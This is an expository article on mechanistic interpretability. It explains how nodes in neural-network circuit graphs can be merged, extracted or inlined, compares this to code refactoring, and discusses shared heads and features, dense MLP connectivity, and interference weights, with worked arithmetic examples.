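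The outgoing weights of a group of nodes form a table with a row for each node and a column for each target. The table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, is the fewest nodes that can send the targets the same signals, if the original nodes' activations can vary independently. Rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) have rank 1, so one node can replace both, while rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) have rank 2, so two nodes are needed. Five nodes that feed the same two targets can always be merged into two, because a table with two columns cannot have a rank above 2.

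This matters in transformers because all the hidden units in an MLP block write to the same residual stream, so we learn very little about them from the fact that they share targets. It also means that leaving targets out of a circuit makes merging easier. If the circuit in the example includes only the target that receives the sum, the two nodes merge exactly, even though they do different things in the full network.

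### The one-node collapse

Nodes whose only target is the same output can all be merged into one. Suppose 100 hidden ReLU units each receive the same 20 inputs and feed one output, giving 2,000 edges into the hidden units and 100 out of them. Each unit has only one outgoing weight, and any nonzero number is a multiple of any other, so the merging rule applies to all 100. Merging them leaves one node with 20 edges in and one edge out, and that node's value is the network's output.

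This graph matches the network perfectly, and it is cardinally minimal, since no circuit with fewer than one node could work. But it doesn't explain how the network works, because the whole computation happens inside the node. In a deeper network, the algebra does not extend directly to earlier layers, because an earlier unit connects to the ReLUs inside the merged node with different weights. But if the measure of simplicity ignores what is inside a node, a researcher can draw the earlier units inside it too.

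A merging rule therefore needs to limit what a node may contain or penalize it for its contents. The strictest limit requires each node to remain a single unit of the original kind, which allows only the merges based on incoming weights. A penalty is more flexible. Suppose every part inside a node counts as much as a part outside it. In the example with 26 edges, the merged node contains two ReLUs and an addition, so the full drawing has 6 edges into the ReLUs, 2 from them to the sum and 10 from the sum to the targets. That is 18 edges instead of 26, with one more node, so the merge amounts to adding a shared intermediate node. The collapsed network saves no edges, since its full drawing has 2,000 + 100 + 1, one more than it started with.

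*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) groups subcomponents, which are small pieces of a model's weights, to shorten a description of the model, measured in bits. Each subcomponent starts in its own group, and the procedure merges two groups at a time, strongly favouring the merges that shorten the description most. It chooses partly at random because always taking the best available merge could leave it stuck with a poor grouping. Merging continues until only one group remains, and the researchers then keep the groups from the step at which further merging stopped shortening the description.

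### A redundancy test in a sparse transformer

Real networks often repeat a computation only approximately, so researchers need to know how much a merge would lose. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. One of the resulting circuits determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and writes the result to one coordinate of the residual stream, channel 1249. Later layers use the size of that number as a measure of how deeply the list is nested.

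Attention in layer 3 also writes to channel 1249. Everything that reads the channel after that point receives the sum of the two writes, so their outgoing weights are equal and c is 1. The two writes were highly correlated on both the bracket task and ordinary training text, and Gao and colleagues suspected that layer 3 was only amplifying what layer 2 had written.

To check, they replaced layer 3's write with a linear function of layer 2's write and measured how much worse the model became at predicting its training text. The loss rose by 7 × 10⁻⁴ nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), less than a fifth of the 4 × 10⁻³ increase from setting layer 3's write to zero. Most of what layer 3's write contributed was already available from layer 2, so Gao and colleagues removed layer 3's attention from the circuit and scaled up layer 2's write to compensate.

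They made a similar change at the end of the circuit, where the final MLP block adjusts the output scores. Replacing that block's output with a linear function increased the loss by 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token, compared with 2.69 × 10⁻⁴ for zeroing it. Their pruning algorithm can delete nodes but not combine them, so the circuit they finally drew, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is small partly because they merged nodes by hand.

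Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling is a powerful operation that can "hide" superposition if researchers apply it generally. Suppose layer 3 wrote 0.9 times the nesting depth plus a small signal for "inside a function call". The two writes would still be highly correlated, and a linear replacement would keep the depth and drop the other signal. The bracket circuit would still work, but the graph would be missing a feature that the network represents.

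In the bracket circuit, they concluded that such hidden superposition was unlikely because the layer 3 attention seemed easy to interpret, with one head doing essentially what layer 2 does and another copying layer 2's result. The small average increase in loss is weaker evidence than it may appear. An increase of 7 × 10⁻⁴ nats per token could be a tiny increase on every token, or 0.7 nats on one token in a thousand, as we would expect from losing a rare but useful feature.

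### Folding units into their neighbours

Gao and colleagues replaced one node with a function of one other. *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification* (Asiaee, 2026) extends this idea to many units at once. The method replaces each unit with either a constant or a weighted sum of units that stay in the network, plus a constant. It then removes the unit and adjusts the remaining weights.

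Say that unit 3 is roughly 0.5 + 2a₁, and that a target reads unit 1 with weight 1 and unit 3 with weight 4. Substituting the formula gives

a₁ + 4(0.5 + 2a₁) = 9a₁ + 2

So the method deletes unit 3, raises unit 1's weight from 1 to 9 and adds 2 to the target's constant. This step is exact, so all the error comes from approximating unit 3 as 0.5 + 2a₁. The method fits this approximation on sample inputs, giving more weight to inputs where the loss is more sensitive to unit 3. To reduce computation, it uses only the few remaining units whose activations correlate most strongly with those of the removed unit.

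Asiaee tested the method on a small network that reads handwritten digits, folding only the last hidden layer, which has 512 units. The test runs two images through the original network, overwrites about half of the retained units' activations for one image with those from the other, and does the same in the reduced network. It then checks whether the two networks still choose the same digit.

The simpler option was to replace units with their average values. With 384 units left, the reduced network agreed with the original 95% of the time. With 256 left, agreement fell to 78%, although accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 98%. A reduced network can thus give the right answers but respond quite differently from the original when someone changes its internal state.

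Folding units into their neighbours had mixed results too. With only 64 units left, the folded network chose the same digit as the original about 5 percentage points more often than when constants were used, but its probabilities were further from the original's, with a KL divergence 1.18 higher. Asiaee calls this a tradeoff and doesn't claim that folding is better overall. One possible reason is that the fit relies on units that normally vary together, and the test breaks those patterns by mixing activations from two images.

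Asiaee also showed that a selection rule can depend on how units are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't change what the network computes. Doubling a ReLU unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged but quadruples the activation's variance. A common pruning rule removes the units whose activations vary least, so rescaling can change which units it removes. In a test that kept 256 units, random rescaling by factors between 0.01 and 100 lowered agreement with the original network from 78% to 59%. Of all the units kept before or after rescaling, only 40% were kept both times. Multiplying the variance by the squared length of the outgoing weights fixes the problem, because the two changes cancel. Rescaling doesn't affect the proportionality condition for exact merging either, since it changes c but not whether a suitable c exists.

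### Supernodes and feature splitting

Researchers most often merge nodes informally. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which show how transcoder features affect one another on a single prompt. Even after pruning, such a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers grouped related features by hand into "supernodes". For instance, in a prompt that the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They form one supernode because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

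This is looser than the algebraic condition, because the edges have the same sign but need not be proportional. The difference is invisible on a single prompt, because each edge in an attribution graph has one fixed value, so adding the members' edges always gives each target the right total. In the sum-and-difference example, with activations 3 and 1, a supernode with edges of 4 and 2 is exact for that prompt.

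The usual intervention test, which scales all the features in a supernode by the same factor, doesn't reveal the problem either. In the example, doubling both activations sends 8 and 4 to the targets, as the merged graph predicts. A researcher could discover that the two nodes have different functions only by changing one without the other, or by using a second prompt on which their activations have a different ratio.

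Supernodes are useful partly because of feature splitting. In an SAE or transcoder with a larger dictionary, one general feature often splits into several specific ones. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. The number of nodes in a circuit therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

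Merging can undo a split if the resulting features still have proportional outgoing weights. Suppose a "France" feature splits into features for recipes, football and politics, and all three feed the same 10 targets in the same proportions. Merging them removes two nodes and 20 edges and restores the general feature. But if the football feature also feeds a "World Cup" feature, the merged node would make every French recipe evidence for the World Cup. This doesn't matter in a circuit for naming capitals, where the World Cup feature isn't used, but it would be an error in a decomposition of the whole network.

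Some repetition can be merged during training instead. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP block and predicts a contribution to the outputs of that block and later ones. A single feature can therefore represent a signal that several layers amplify, which would otherwise need a node in each layer. Hanna and colleagues say that these transcoders give sparser circuits but are harder to train. Users of their software library still form supernodes themselves, by grouping nodes they think have similar functions.

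Grouping by hand is slow. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, estimates that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyse the graph for one prompt. Birardi's method measures how features respond to additional prompts that keep a concept but change its context, and groups features that respond similarly. This adds evidence from other inputs, which a single attribution graph lacks.

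Another approach is to give a language model descriptions of the features and ask it to group them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested this on questions such as "The capital of the state containing Burlington is". The model placed 60% of transcoder features in groups, but only 22% of MLP neurons. In the Burlington example, it found a "Vermont" group among the transcoder features but none among the neurons. The paper reports a group for the intermediate state in 97 of 100 such questions. The low figure for neurons suggests that many have no clear concept to group by, though their descriptions may also have been poor.

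*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that comes closer to the algebra. For every unit in a circuit, it estimates how much each word of the prompt contributes to the unit's activation and how much the unit contributes to each likely next word. Two units count as similar only if both sets of numbers point in similar directions. Units with outgoing effects (1, 1) and (1, −1) get a similarity of zero because those directions are at right angles, so there is no basis for grouping them.

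Arora and colleagues also keep units with opposite effects apart, although the algebra would merge them. Weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) satisfy the proportionality condition with c = −1, and one node carrying a₁ − a₂ replaces both units exactly. But switching off such a group might change very little, because the two effects partly cancel, and the group would look unimportant. With 64 groups, 0.0% of the pairs that shared a group had wholly opposite effects, compared with about 10% under a standard clustering method. The groups were also much more even in size, which Arora and colleagues wanted so that no large cluster would dominate the analysis.

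The groups had distinct effects on the model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues switched off a group labelled "capital city first token", the model's top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Switching off a "Dallas Texas" group cut Austin to 52.7% and raised Oklahoma to 22.1%. But the groups were only weakly separated, scoring 0.19 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1. Arora and colleagues also chose the number of groups by hand, so the number of supernodes in the final graph doesn't show how many distinct jobs the network's units do.

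## Feature reuse and the refactoring analogy

Programmers also merge duplicates as part of refactoring, which means restructuring a program without changing what it does, usually to make it easier to read or modify. *Refactoring as a way to understand code* (2015), a blog post by a researcher who often works with undocumented code, describes refactoring unfamiliar code to learn what it does, because the writer learned very little from just reading it. Researchers can likewise rearrange a circuit to learn what it does.

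Interpretability researchers more often compare their work to reverse engineering than to refactoring. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah likens a network's weights to a compiled program, which a machine can run but a person can hardly read, and its architecture to the virtual machine that runs the program. On the podcast AXRP (2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda similarly likened the field to working back from a compiled program to its source code. But code recovered this way can still be long and repetitive, as can the first graph that researchers get out of a network, and someone then has to simplify it.

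### Four refactoring steps

Each common refactoring step corresponds to an operation on a circuit. The examples in the second column come from an imaginary program that runs an online shop.

| Step | In the shop's program | In a circuit | Exact when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove dead code | Delete a discount calculation whose result nothing uses | Delete a node | The node never affects any output |
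| Remove duplicates | Replace two functions that both add tax with one | Merge two nodes | The weights meet one of the proportionality conditions for merging |
| Extract a function | Move a sum that three pages each work out into one function | Add an intermediate node that several targets read | The new edges reproduce the old weights |
| Inline a trivial function | Replace a function that only doubles x with 2x | Delete an intermediate node and connect its sources to its targets | The node is linear |

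Code is dead only if no part of the program needs it. An attention head that plays no role in the IOI task isn't dead code, because the model may need it for other text. A search such as ACDC deletes most of the program and keeps only what one task requires, so it isn't refactoring. Strict refactoring preserves all of the program's behaviour. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* draws a related distinction between explaining one part of a network fully, which is like taking a subset, and describing the whole network at a higher level, which is like taking a quotient because it treats many different details as the same. Both lose information. A circuit for one task is a subset in this sense.

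### Extracting a shared node

The step that creates reuse is extracting a function. Suppose ten sources each feed the same ten targets, which takes 100 edges. Let W be the table of weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. If W has rank 1, every weight is a product of one number for the target and one for the source:

Wⱼₖ = uⱼvₖ

A single linear node can then compute h = v₁a₁ + … + v₁₀a₁₀ and send uⱼh to target j. It has ten incoming and ten outgoing edges, so 20 edges replace 100. The targets receive the same totals as before because the sources' outgoing weights are all multiples of one another, as in an exact merge.

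If W has rank r, the graph needs r linear intermediates. With k sources and m targets, each intermediate has k + m edges, so adding them saves edges when

r(k + m) < km

For ten sources and ten targets, this means r must be below 5. Four intermediates need 80 edges, while five need 100 and save nothing. With 100 sources and 100 targets, the limit rises to 50, so larger layers can have more intermediates and still save edges.

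The cost formula from earlier also charges for nodes. If one node costs as much as p edges, where p = 1/λ, the condition becomes

r < km / (k + m + p)

| Price of a node, in edges | Highest rank worth extracting (10 sources, 10 targets) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 80 | none |

At a price of 80, even the rank 1 case only breaks even, because the 80 edges it saves pay for exactly one node.

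The same arithmetic shows when inlining a node makes a circuit simpler. Removing a linear node with *a* sources and *b* targets replaces *a* + *b* edges with *ab* edges, so it simplifies the circuit when *ab* < *a* + *b* + *p*, where *p* is the number of edges one node counts as. If *p* = 0, this holds only for nodes with a single source or a single target. If *p* = 5, it also holds for a node with three sources and three targets, since 9 is less than 6 + 5.

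When the rank is above 1, there are many ways to choose the intermediates. Suppose W has rank 2 and one researcher finds intermediates x and y. Another could use s = x + y and d = x − y instead. A target that received 3x + y now receives 2s + d, which is the same number. Any invertible mixture of x and y works equally well, so the weights alone don't determine which intermediates are the real ones. With rank 1, we can only rescale the node, for example by doubling its value and halving its outgoing weights.

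Counting edges sometimes settles the choice. Suppose x reads only the first five sources and feeds only the first five targets, while y does the same for the other five of each. Together they need 20 edges. The mixtures s and d each read all ten sources and feed all ten targets, so they need 40. But if W has no such blocks, the edge count helps little. We can usually save two of the 40 edges by choosing intermediates so that one has no edge from source 1 and the other has none from source 2, but doing the same with sources 3 and 4 would save just as many.

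A trained network's weights rarely have an exactly low rank, so researchers accept some error. Singular value decomposition finds the table of rank r that is closest to W in squared error. It also gives a set of intermediates at right angles to one another, which usually removes the ambiguity. But there is no reason to expect the network's own features to be at right angles, and under superposition they can't all be.

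### Reuse against modularity

Sharing a part makes the whole decomposition smaller, but it can make the circuit for each task larger. Suppose ten tasks need a common computation, and each also needs 5 nodes of its own. A general version of the computation takes 40 nodes, while a version specialised for one task takes 20. With the general version, the network has 40 + 50 = 90 nodes and each task's circuit has 45. With ten specialised copies, the network has 250 nodes, but each circuit has 25. A researcher who cares about one task would prefer the copies, while one who wants to understand the whole network would prefer the shared part.

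Sharing also produces nodes with many edges. If all ten tasks use the general version's result, its last node has at least ten outgoing edges, whereas a specialised copy needs only one. The circuit for a single task includes only one of those ten edges, so the node looks simpler than it is. Editing that node to change the network's behaviour on one task may also change it on the other nine, a familiar problem for programmers who change a widely used function.

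The alternative to sharing is modularity, in which a network falls into separate parts that researchers can study one at a time. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks to be modular. They divide a layer's inputs and outputs into k matching clusters and define the layer's clusterability, C, as

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

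For example, if two weights of 3 lie inside clusters and two weights of 1 run between them, C is 18/20, or 0.9. A fully modular layer has C = 1, and random clusters of equal size give about 1/k.

Ordinary training doesn't produce modular layers by this measure. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best split into two clusters gave C = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random clusters. Golechha and colleagues then rewarded high clusterability during training, using four clusters fixed in advance. A small transformer trained this way learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and solved the task completely with every part of the model fully clustered.

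They used ACDC-style pruning to find the circuit for each CIFAR-10 category. An earlier version of the paper reported that circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average than those in the modular one. This may be mostly because the modular network has fewer connections for a circuit to include, rather than because its clusters divide up the work. Splitting a layer into four separate clusters removes three quarters of its possible connections, so a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 2,500 usable weights instead of 10,000.

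In the revised version of their paper, Golechha and colleagues conclude that modular training did not make clusters specialise in tasks any more than ordinary training did. They tested this by switching clusters off one at a time, and by running the network with only one cluster on. In the modular CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network also specialised in categories. In GPT-2 and Pythia, one cluster alone could rarely handle an example, with or without modular training. The earlier version of the paper had claimed an advantage for the modular GPT-2, in which one or two clusters were enough for most examples.

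Béna and Goodman similarly found, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, that dividing a small artificial network into modules didn't guarantee that the modules did different things, except when the division was extreme. A graph with few edges between its clusters can therefore be just as hard to understand task by task as one with many.

Penalising complexity doesn't always lead to shared circuits. *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, an MIT thesis, describes penalties on circuit complexity that produced sparse connections, but also duplicate circuits and weights with the same value in different places. Identical copies add nodes and edges, but they add few bits to a description if the repeated part can be described once and then marked as repeated.

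### Shared heads

If a language model handled every task differently, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick raised this worry in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) and tested it by comparing IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. In Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects of different colours, and the model has to name the colour of one of them.

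Of the 32 attention heads in at least one of the two circuits, 25 were in both. Two circuits of the same sizes, chosen at random from the model's 384 heads, would share about two. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy the answer from earlier in the text. The circuits differ mainly in the middle layers. In IOI, three "inhibition" heads reduce the copying heads' attention to the wrong name, while in Colored Objects, three other heads direct their attention to the relevant object.

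Merullo and colleagues also intervened on parts of the IOI circuit that are missing from the Colored Objects circuit. On Colored Objects, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but didn't help, because they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads so that the model worked more as it does on IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is better evidence of reuse than the overlap between the circuits, because it shows that the copying heads respond to the same kind of signal in both tasks.

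The two tasks are similar, though, since both involve copying one item from a short list. The circuit in GPT-2 small that completes dates with a later year shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in the same model. Overlap is also a crude measure, because a head counts as shared even if it does different jobs in the two tasks, like the head in the Python model that did different jobs at two positions. And two circuits for the same task can have no overlap. In the XOR network from earlier, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} both give the right output on every input but share no nodes.

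Later work has found partial reuse. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Nainani and colleagues changed the wording of IOI prompts and found that the model reused the circuit with some additional input edges. The 2026 paper also reports its own test, in which heads selected on symbolic prompts still had an effect on prompts in ordinary language. But both kinds of prompt called for a yes or no answer, so the heads might play the same role only in producing that answer, not in weighing the evidence. The paper warns against assuming that reuse will either occur or fail in a new setting.

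### Shared features

A feature is a smaller unit than an attention head, so it is easier to tell whether two tasks use it for the same purpose. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the graphs they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. Many features were therefore active in every language but contributed little to the answer in at least one, so counting active features alone would overstate how much of the circuit the languages share.

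"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested the features shared across languages more directly by switching off the features for "opposite" and switching on features for "synonym" found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the right language for each prompt. The synonym features had to be set to about four times their normal strength to take effect, and this threshold was roughly the same in each language. The later features that choose the output language were specific to each language. English was partly a default, in that the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

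Lindsey and colleagues found another clear case in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The same feature is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helps predict the end minute of an observation that starts at minute 6, where observations usually last about 39 minutes. In an academic citation, it is active when the volume number is 36 and the year before the journal's founding was 1959, which gives a publication year of 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

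This closely resembles a shared function in a program, but a function normally returns its result to its caller, and this kind of feature also pushes the model to output the result. To evaluate (4 + 5) × 3, the model has to use 9 without outputting it. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default, and they also feed the next step when other features indicate that the calculation continues. The graph must therefore include the features that determine how the model uses the result.

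Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because the method worked on them, and they say it gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To measure sharing more broadly, they compared paragraphs with their translations. They scored each pair by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activates 100 features and 60 are the same, the score is 60/140, or 43%. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

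Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later reported that the score also depends on the length of the text, with longer passages overlapping more. This could mean that the model builds up a fuller representation as it reads, or that irrelevant activations accumulate. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. Last sentences overlapped more than first sentences when they were translations of each other, and less when they were unrelated. That supports the first explanation, though Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. Because the score changes with length, no single percentage describes how much a model shares between languages.

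Studies of other models also find shared features. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found very similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in the later layers. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) examined features for number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Ablating only the multilingual features reduced classifier performance to near chance across languages. One explanation, from a researcher quoted in MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data*, is that a model doesn't need to duplicate the knowledge that languages have in common, which is much the same reason programmers give for extracting a function.

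### Where the analogy fails

A compiled program usually has source code that a reverse engineer could check an answer against if it were available, but a trained network has none. Two researchers may extract different intermediates from the same weights, as with x, y and s, d above, and they have no original to compare them with. *Program synthesis via mechanistic interpretability* (2024) aims to turn trained networks into ordinary code. This is the reverse of earlier work by Lindner and colleagues, who automatically convert code into networks and so do have source code to compare with. For a trained network, researchers can show at most that the new code behaves the same way, and many different programs would pass that test.

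Correct refactoring also preserves a program's behaviour exactly, but most rewrites of a circuit are approximate, and even small errors can add up. If each rewrite changes the model's answer on a different 1% of prompts, then after 20 rewrites the simplified network answers 20% of prompts differently from the original.

The most readable program isn't always the shortest. Web developers often "minify" code before publishing it, by removing spaces and replacing descriptive names with single letters. The shorter program does the same thing but is much harder to read. Programmers also keep small functions they use only once, because a good name makes the step's purpose clear.

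Minimizing the number of nodes and edges would remove such steps from a circuit. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the simplified graph has a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". The "Texas" node has one source and one target on this route, so inlining it always lowers this count and leaves an edge straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin". But Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also takes a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The smaller graph would combine both routes into one edge, so it would not show that the model identifies the state. It would also have no "Texas" node to change. The researchers confirmed that the intermediate step was real by replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones, which made the model answer "Sacramento".

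## Why the hidden units of MLP layers form dense graphs

In most of the small examples so far, each node connected to only a few others. But in a transformer, almost every hidden unit in an MLP block connects directly to almost every hidden unit in every later block. Counting edges or comparing targets therefore does little to show which units belong together.

### The direct weight between two units

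Hidden unit i adds its write vector wᵢ, scaled by its activation aᵢ, to the residual stream. It therefore contributes aᵢ(rⱼ · wᵢ) to the input of a later unit j with read vector rⱼ. The direct weight from i to j is rⱼ · wᵢ, one of the virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues describe. If wᵢ = (0, 0, 3) and rⱼ = (1, 0, 2), the direct weight is 6.

A direct weight is zero only if the two vectors are exactly perpendicular, and nothing in ordinary training makes them so. Two random vectors of length 1 with 768 coordinates, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, typically have a small but nonzero dot product of about 1/√768, or 0.036.

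Almost no choice of weights would remove most of these edges. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 write vectors in a space of 768 dimensions. For almost every choice of weights, every set of 768 write vectors is linearly independent and so spans the space, which means no nonzero read vector can be perpendicular to all 768. A later unit can then have a direct weight of zero from at most 767 units in the block, which leaves at least 2,305 nonzero edges.

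The total follows from GPT-2's default width of 768 and default depth of 12 layers, both listed in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, and from the 3,072 hidden units per block given in *Step 01* of Modular's guide to building the model.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edges between two blocks | 3,072 × 3,072 | 9,437,184 |
| Pairs of blocks | 12 × 11 / 2 | 66 |
| Unit-to-unit edges in the network | 9,437,184 × 66 | 622,854,144 |
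| Weights in the MLP blocks | 2 × 768 × 3,072 × 12 | 56,623,104 |

Reading the whole graph at one edge per second would take nearly 20 years. It has 11 times as many edges as the MLP blocks have weights. For a model with L layers, n hidden units per block and a stream of width d, this ratio is (L − 1)n/(4d). When n is 4d, as it is here, the ratio is L − 1, so a 50-layer model of the same shape would have 49 times as many edges as MLP weights. The count leaves out connections that pass through attention heads.

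### Routing through the residual stream

Drawing the stream's 768 coordinates, or channels, as nodes reduces the number of edges. Each unit in the earlier block then has 768 edges to the channels, and each unit in the later block has 768 edges from them. That makes 2 × 3,072 × 768 = 4,718,592 edges for one pair of blocks, half the number needed to connect the units directly. The saving is larger over the whole network, because the same edges from a unit to the channels connect it to every later block. The whole graph has one edge for each of the 56.6 million MLP weights, plus a few thousand that carry each channel from one layer to the next.

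This is the refactoring step of extracting shared intermediates, and it lowers the edge count. But the channels need not mean anything. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* explains that rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to compensate would not change the model's behaviour. Suppose a unit writes (5, 0) and a later unit has read vector (2, 1), so the direct weight is 10. One rotation turns these vectors into (3, 4) and (0.4, 2.2). The direct weight is still 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 2.2 = 10, but the first unit now writes to two channels instead of one.

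The graph of channels therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, while the much larger graph of hidden units doesn't. Channel 1249 in Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did have a clear meaning, but they had trained that model with most of its weights forced to zero. Rotating the residual stream would make many of those weights nonzero, so their training favoured some coordinates over others.

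### What density does to the criteria

In GPT-2 small, each unit in the first block feeds all 33,792 units in the later blocks, so grouping units by their targets puts the whole block in one group. Exact merging requires a stricter condition, that the units have proportional outgoing weights. Because the later read vectors span the whole stream, two units meet this condition only if their write vectors are multiples of each other, which hardly ever happens. Counting a unit's targets as a measure of reuse doesn't distinguish units within a block, since they all get the same score.

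Dropping small weights can change a unit's input substantially, because there are so many of them that their effects can add up. Suppose a unit receives one edge of weight 1 and 3,000 edges with weights of 0.03 or −0.03 at random, and all the sources have activation 1. A threshold of 0.05 keeps only the strong edge. The other 3,000 typically add up to about 0.03 × √3,000 = 1.6 in magnitude, which is more than the strong edge contributes. The total could be far larger on some inputs. If 1,500 of the weak sources are active and all their edges have positive weights, they contribute 45.

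Normalisation also links units that have zero direct weight between them. GPT-2 normalises the stream before each attention layer and each MLP block, as Modular's *Transformer block* describes. A simplified version divides the stream by its length. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) and a later unit has read vector (1, 0). After normalisation the stream is (1, 0), and the unit receives 1. Now suppose another unit adds (0, 4) to the original stream. Its direct weight to the later unit is zero, but the stream becomes (3, 4), which has length 5, so the later unit receives 3/5 = 0.6.

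Every unit that changes the length of the stream therefore affects every unit that reads it later. The size of this effect depends on everything else in the stream, so no fixed weight can describe it. GPT-2's version also subtracts the average of the channels, but that step is linear, so the direct weights can include it.

### Interference weights

Dense graphs are harder to simplify because the largest weights are not always the meaningful ones. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains how superposition causes this, even when researchers have found the right features. If the features in two layers overlap, the weights between them must overlap too, and some of the resulting connections, called interference weights, do nothing useful.

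In the earlier example, five features are spaced evenly round a circle. If a network only has to copy each feature from its input to its output, the ideal graph has five edges, each with weight 1. But the features pass through two dimensions, so the direct weight from one feature to another's output is the dot product of their arrows. Each feature has a weight of 1 to its own output, 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. The graph has 25 edges, 20 of them unwanted. The unwanted edges can't all be zero, because five arrows in a plane can't all be perpendicular to one another.

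Olah and colleagues trained networks to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. They compared the weights of two networks trained from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In this simple case, the useful weights also stood out by their size.

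Olah and colleagues then used a harder task, in which 128 features shared 16 dimensions and had to affect one another. The useful weights and the interference weights now overlapped in size, as they seem to in real language models, so no threshold could separate them. They describe all of these results as very preliminary.

An interference weight can be defined in two main ways. One is as the difference between the weight in the network and the same weight in an ideal network with room for every feature. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it would leave the network's loss unchanged or lower it. Neither definition is practical to apply to every weight in a large model, because a dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion ordered pairs, and a researcher would have to store or test a weight for each pair.

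Interference weights affect what the network computes. One hypothesis is that they help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Removing these weights from a graph may therefore make the useful connections easier to identify, but it may also make the graph a less accurate guide to what the network will do.

#### Interference in a trained language model

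In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has no normalisation, so fixed weights can describe its direct connections exactly. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, kept the transcoder's error as a separate term, and multiplied out the weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This gave about 331 million weights, over 100 times the original model's parameter count.

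For example, the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

To find such weights, Turner and colleagues used two measures. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of an output token, the effectiveness is

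½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

Here s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives the token. If s is always 1, a weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00008. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, which is over a thousand times greater. Similarly, the "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

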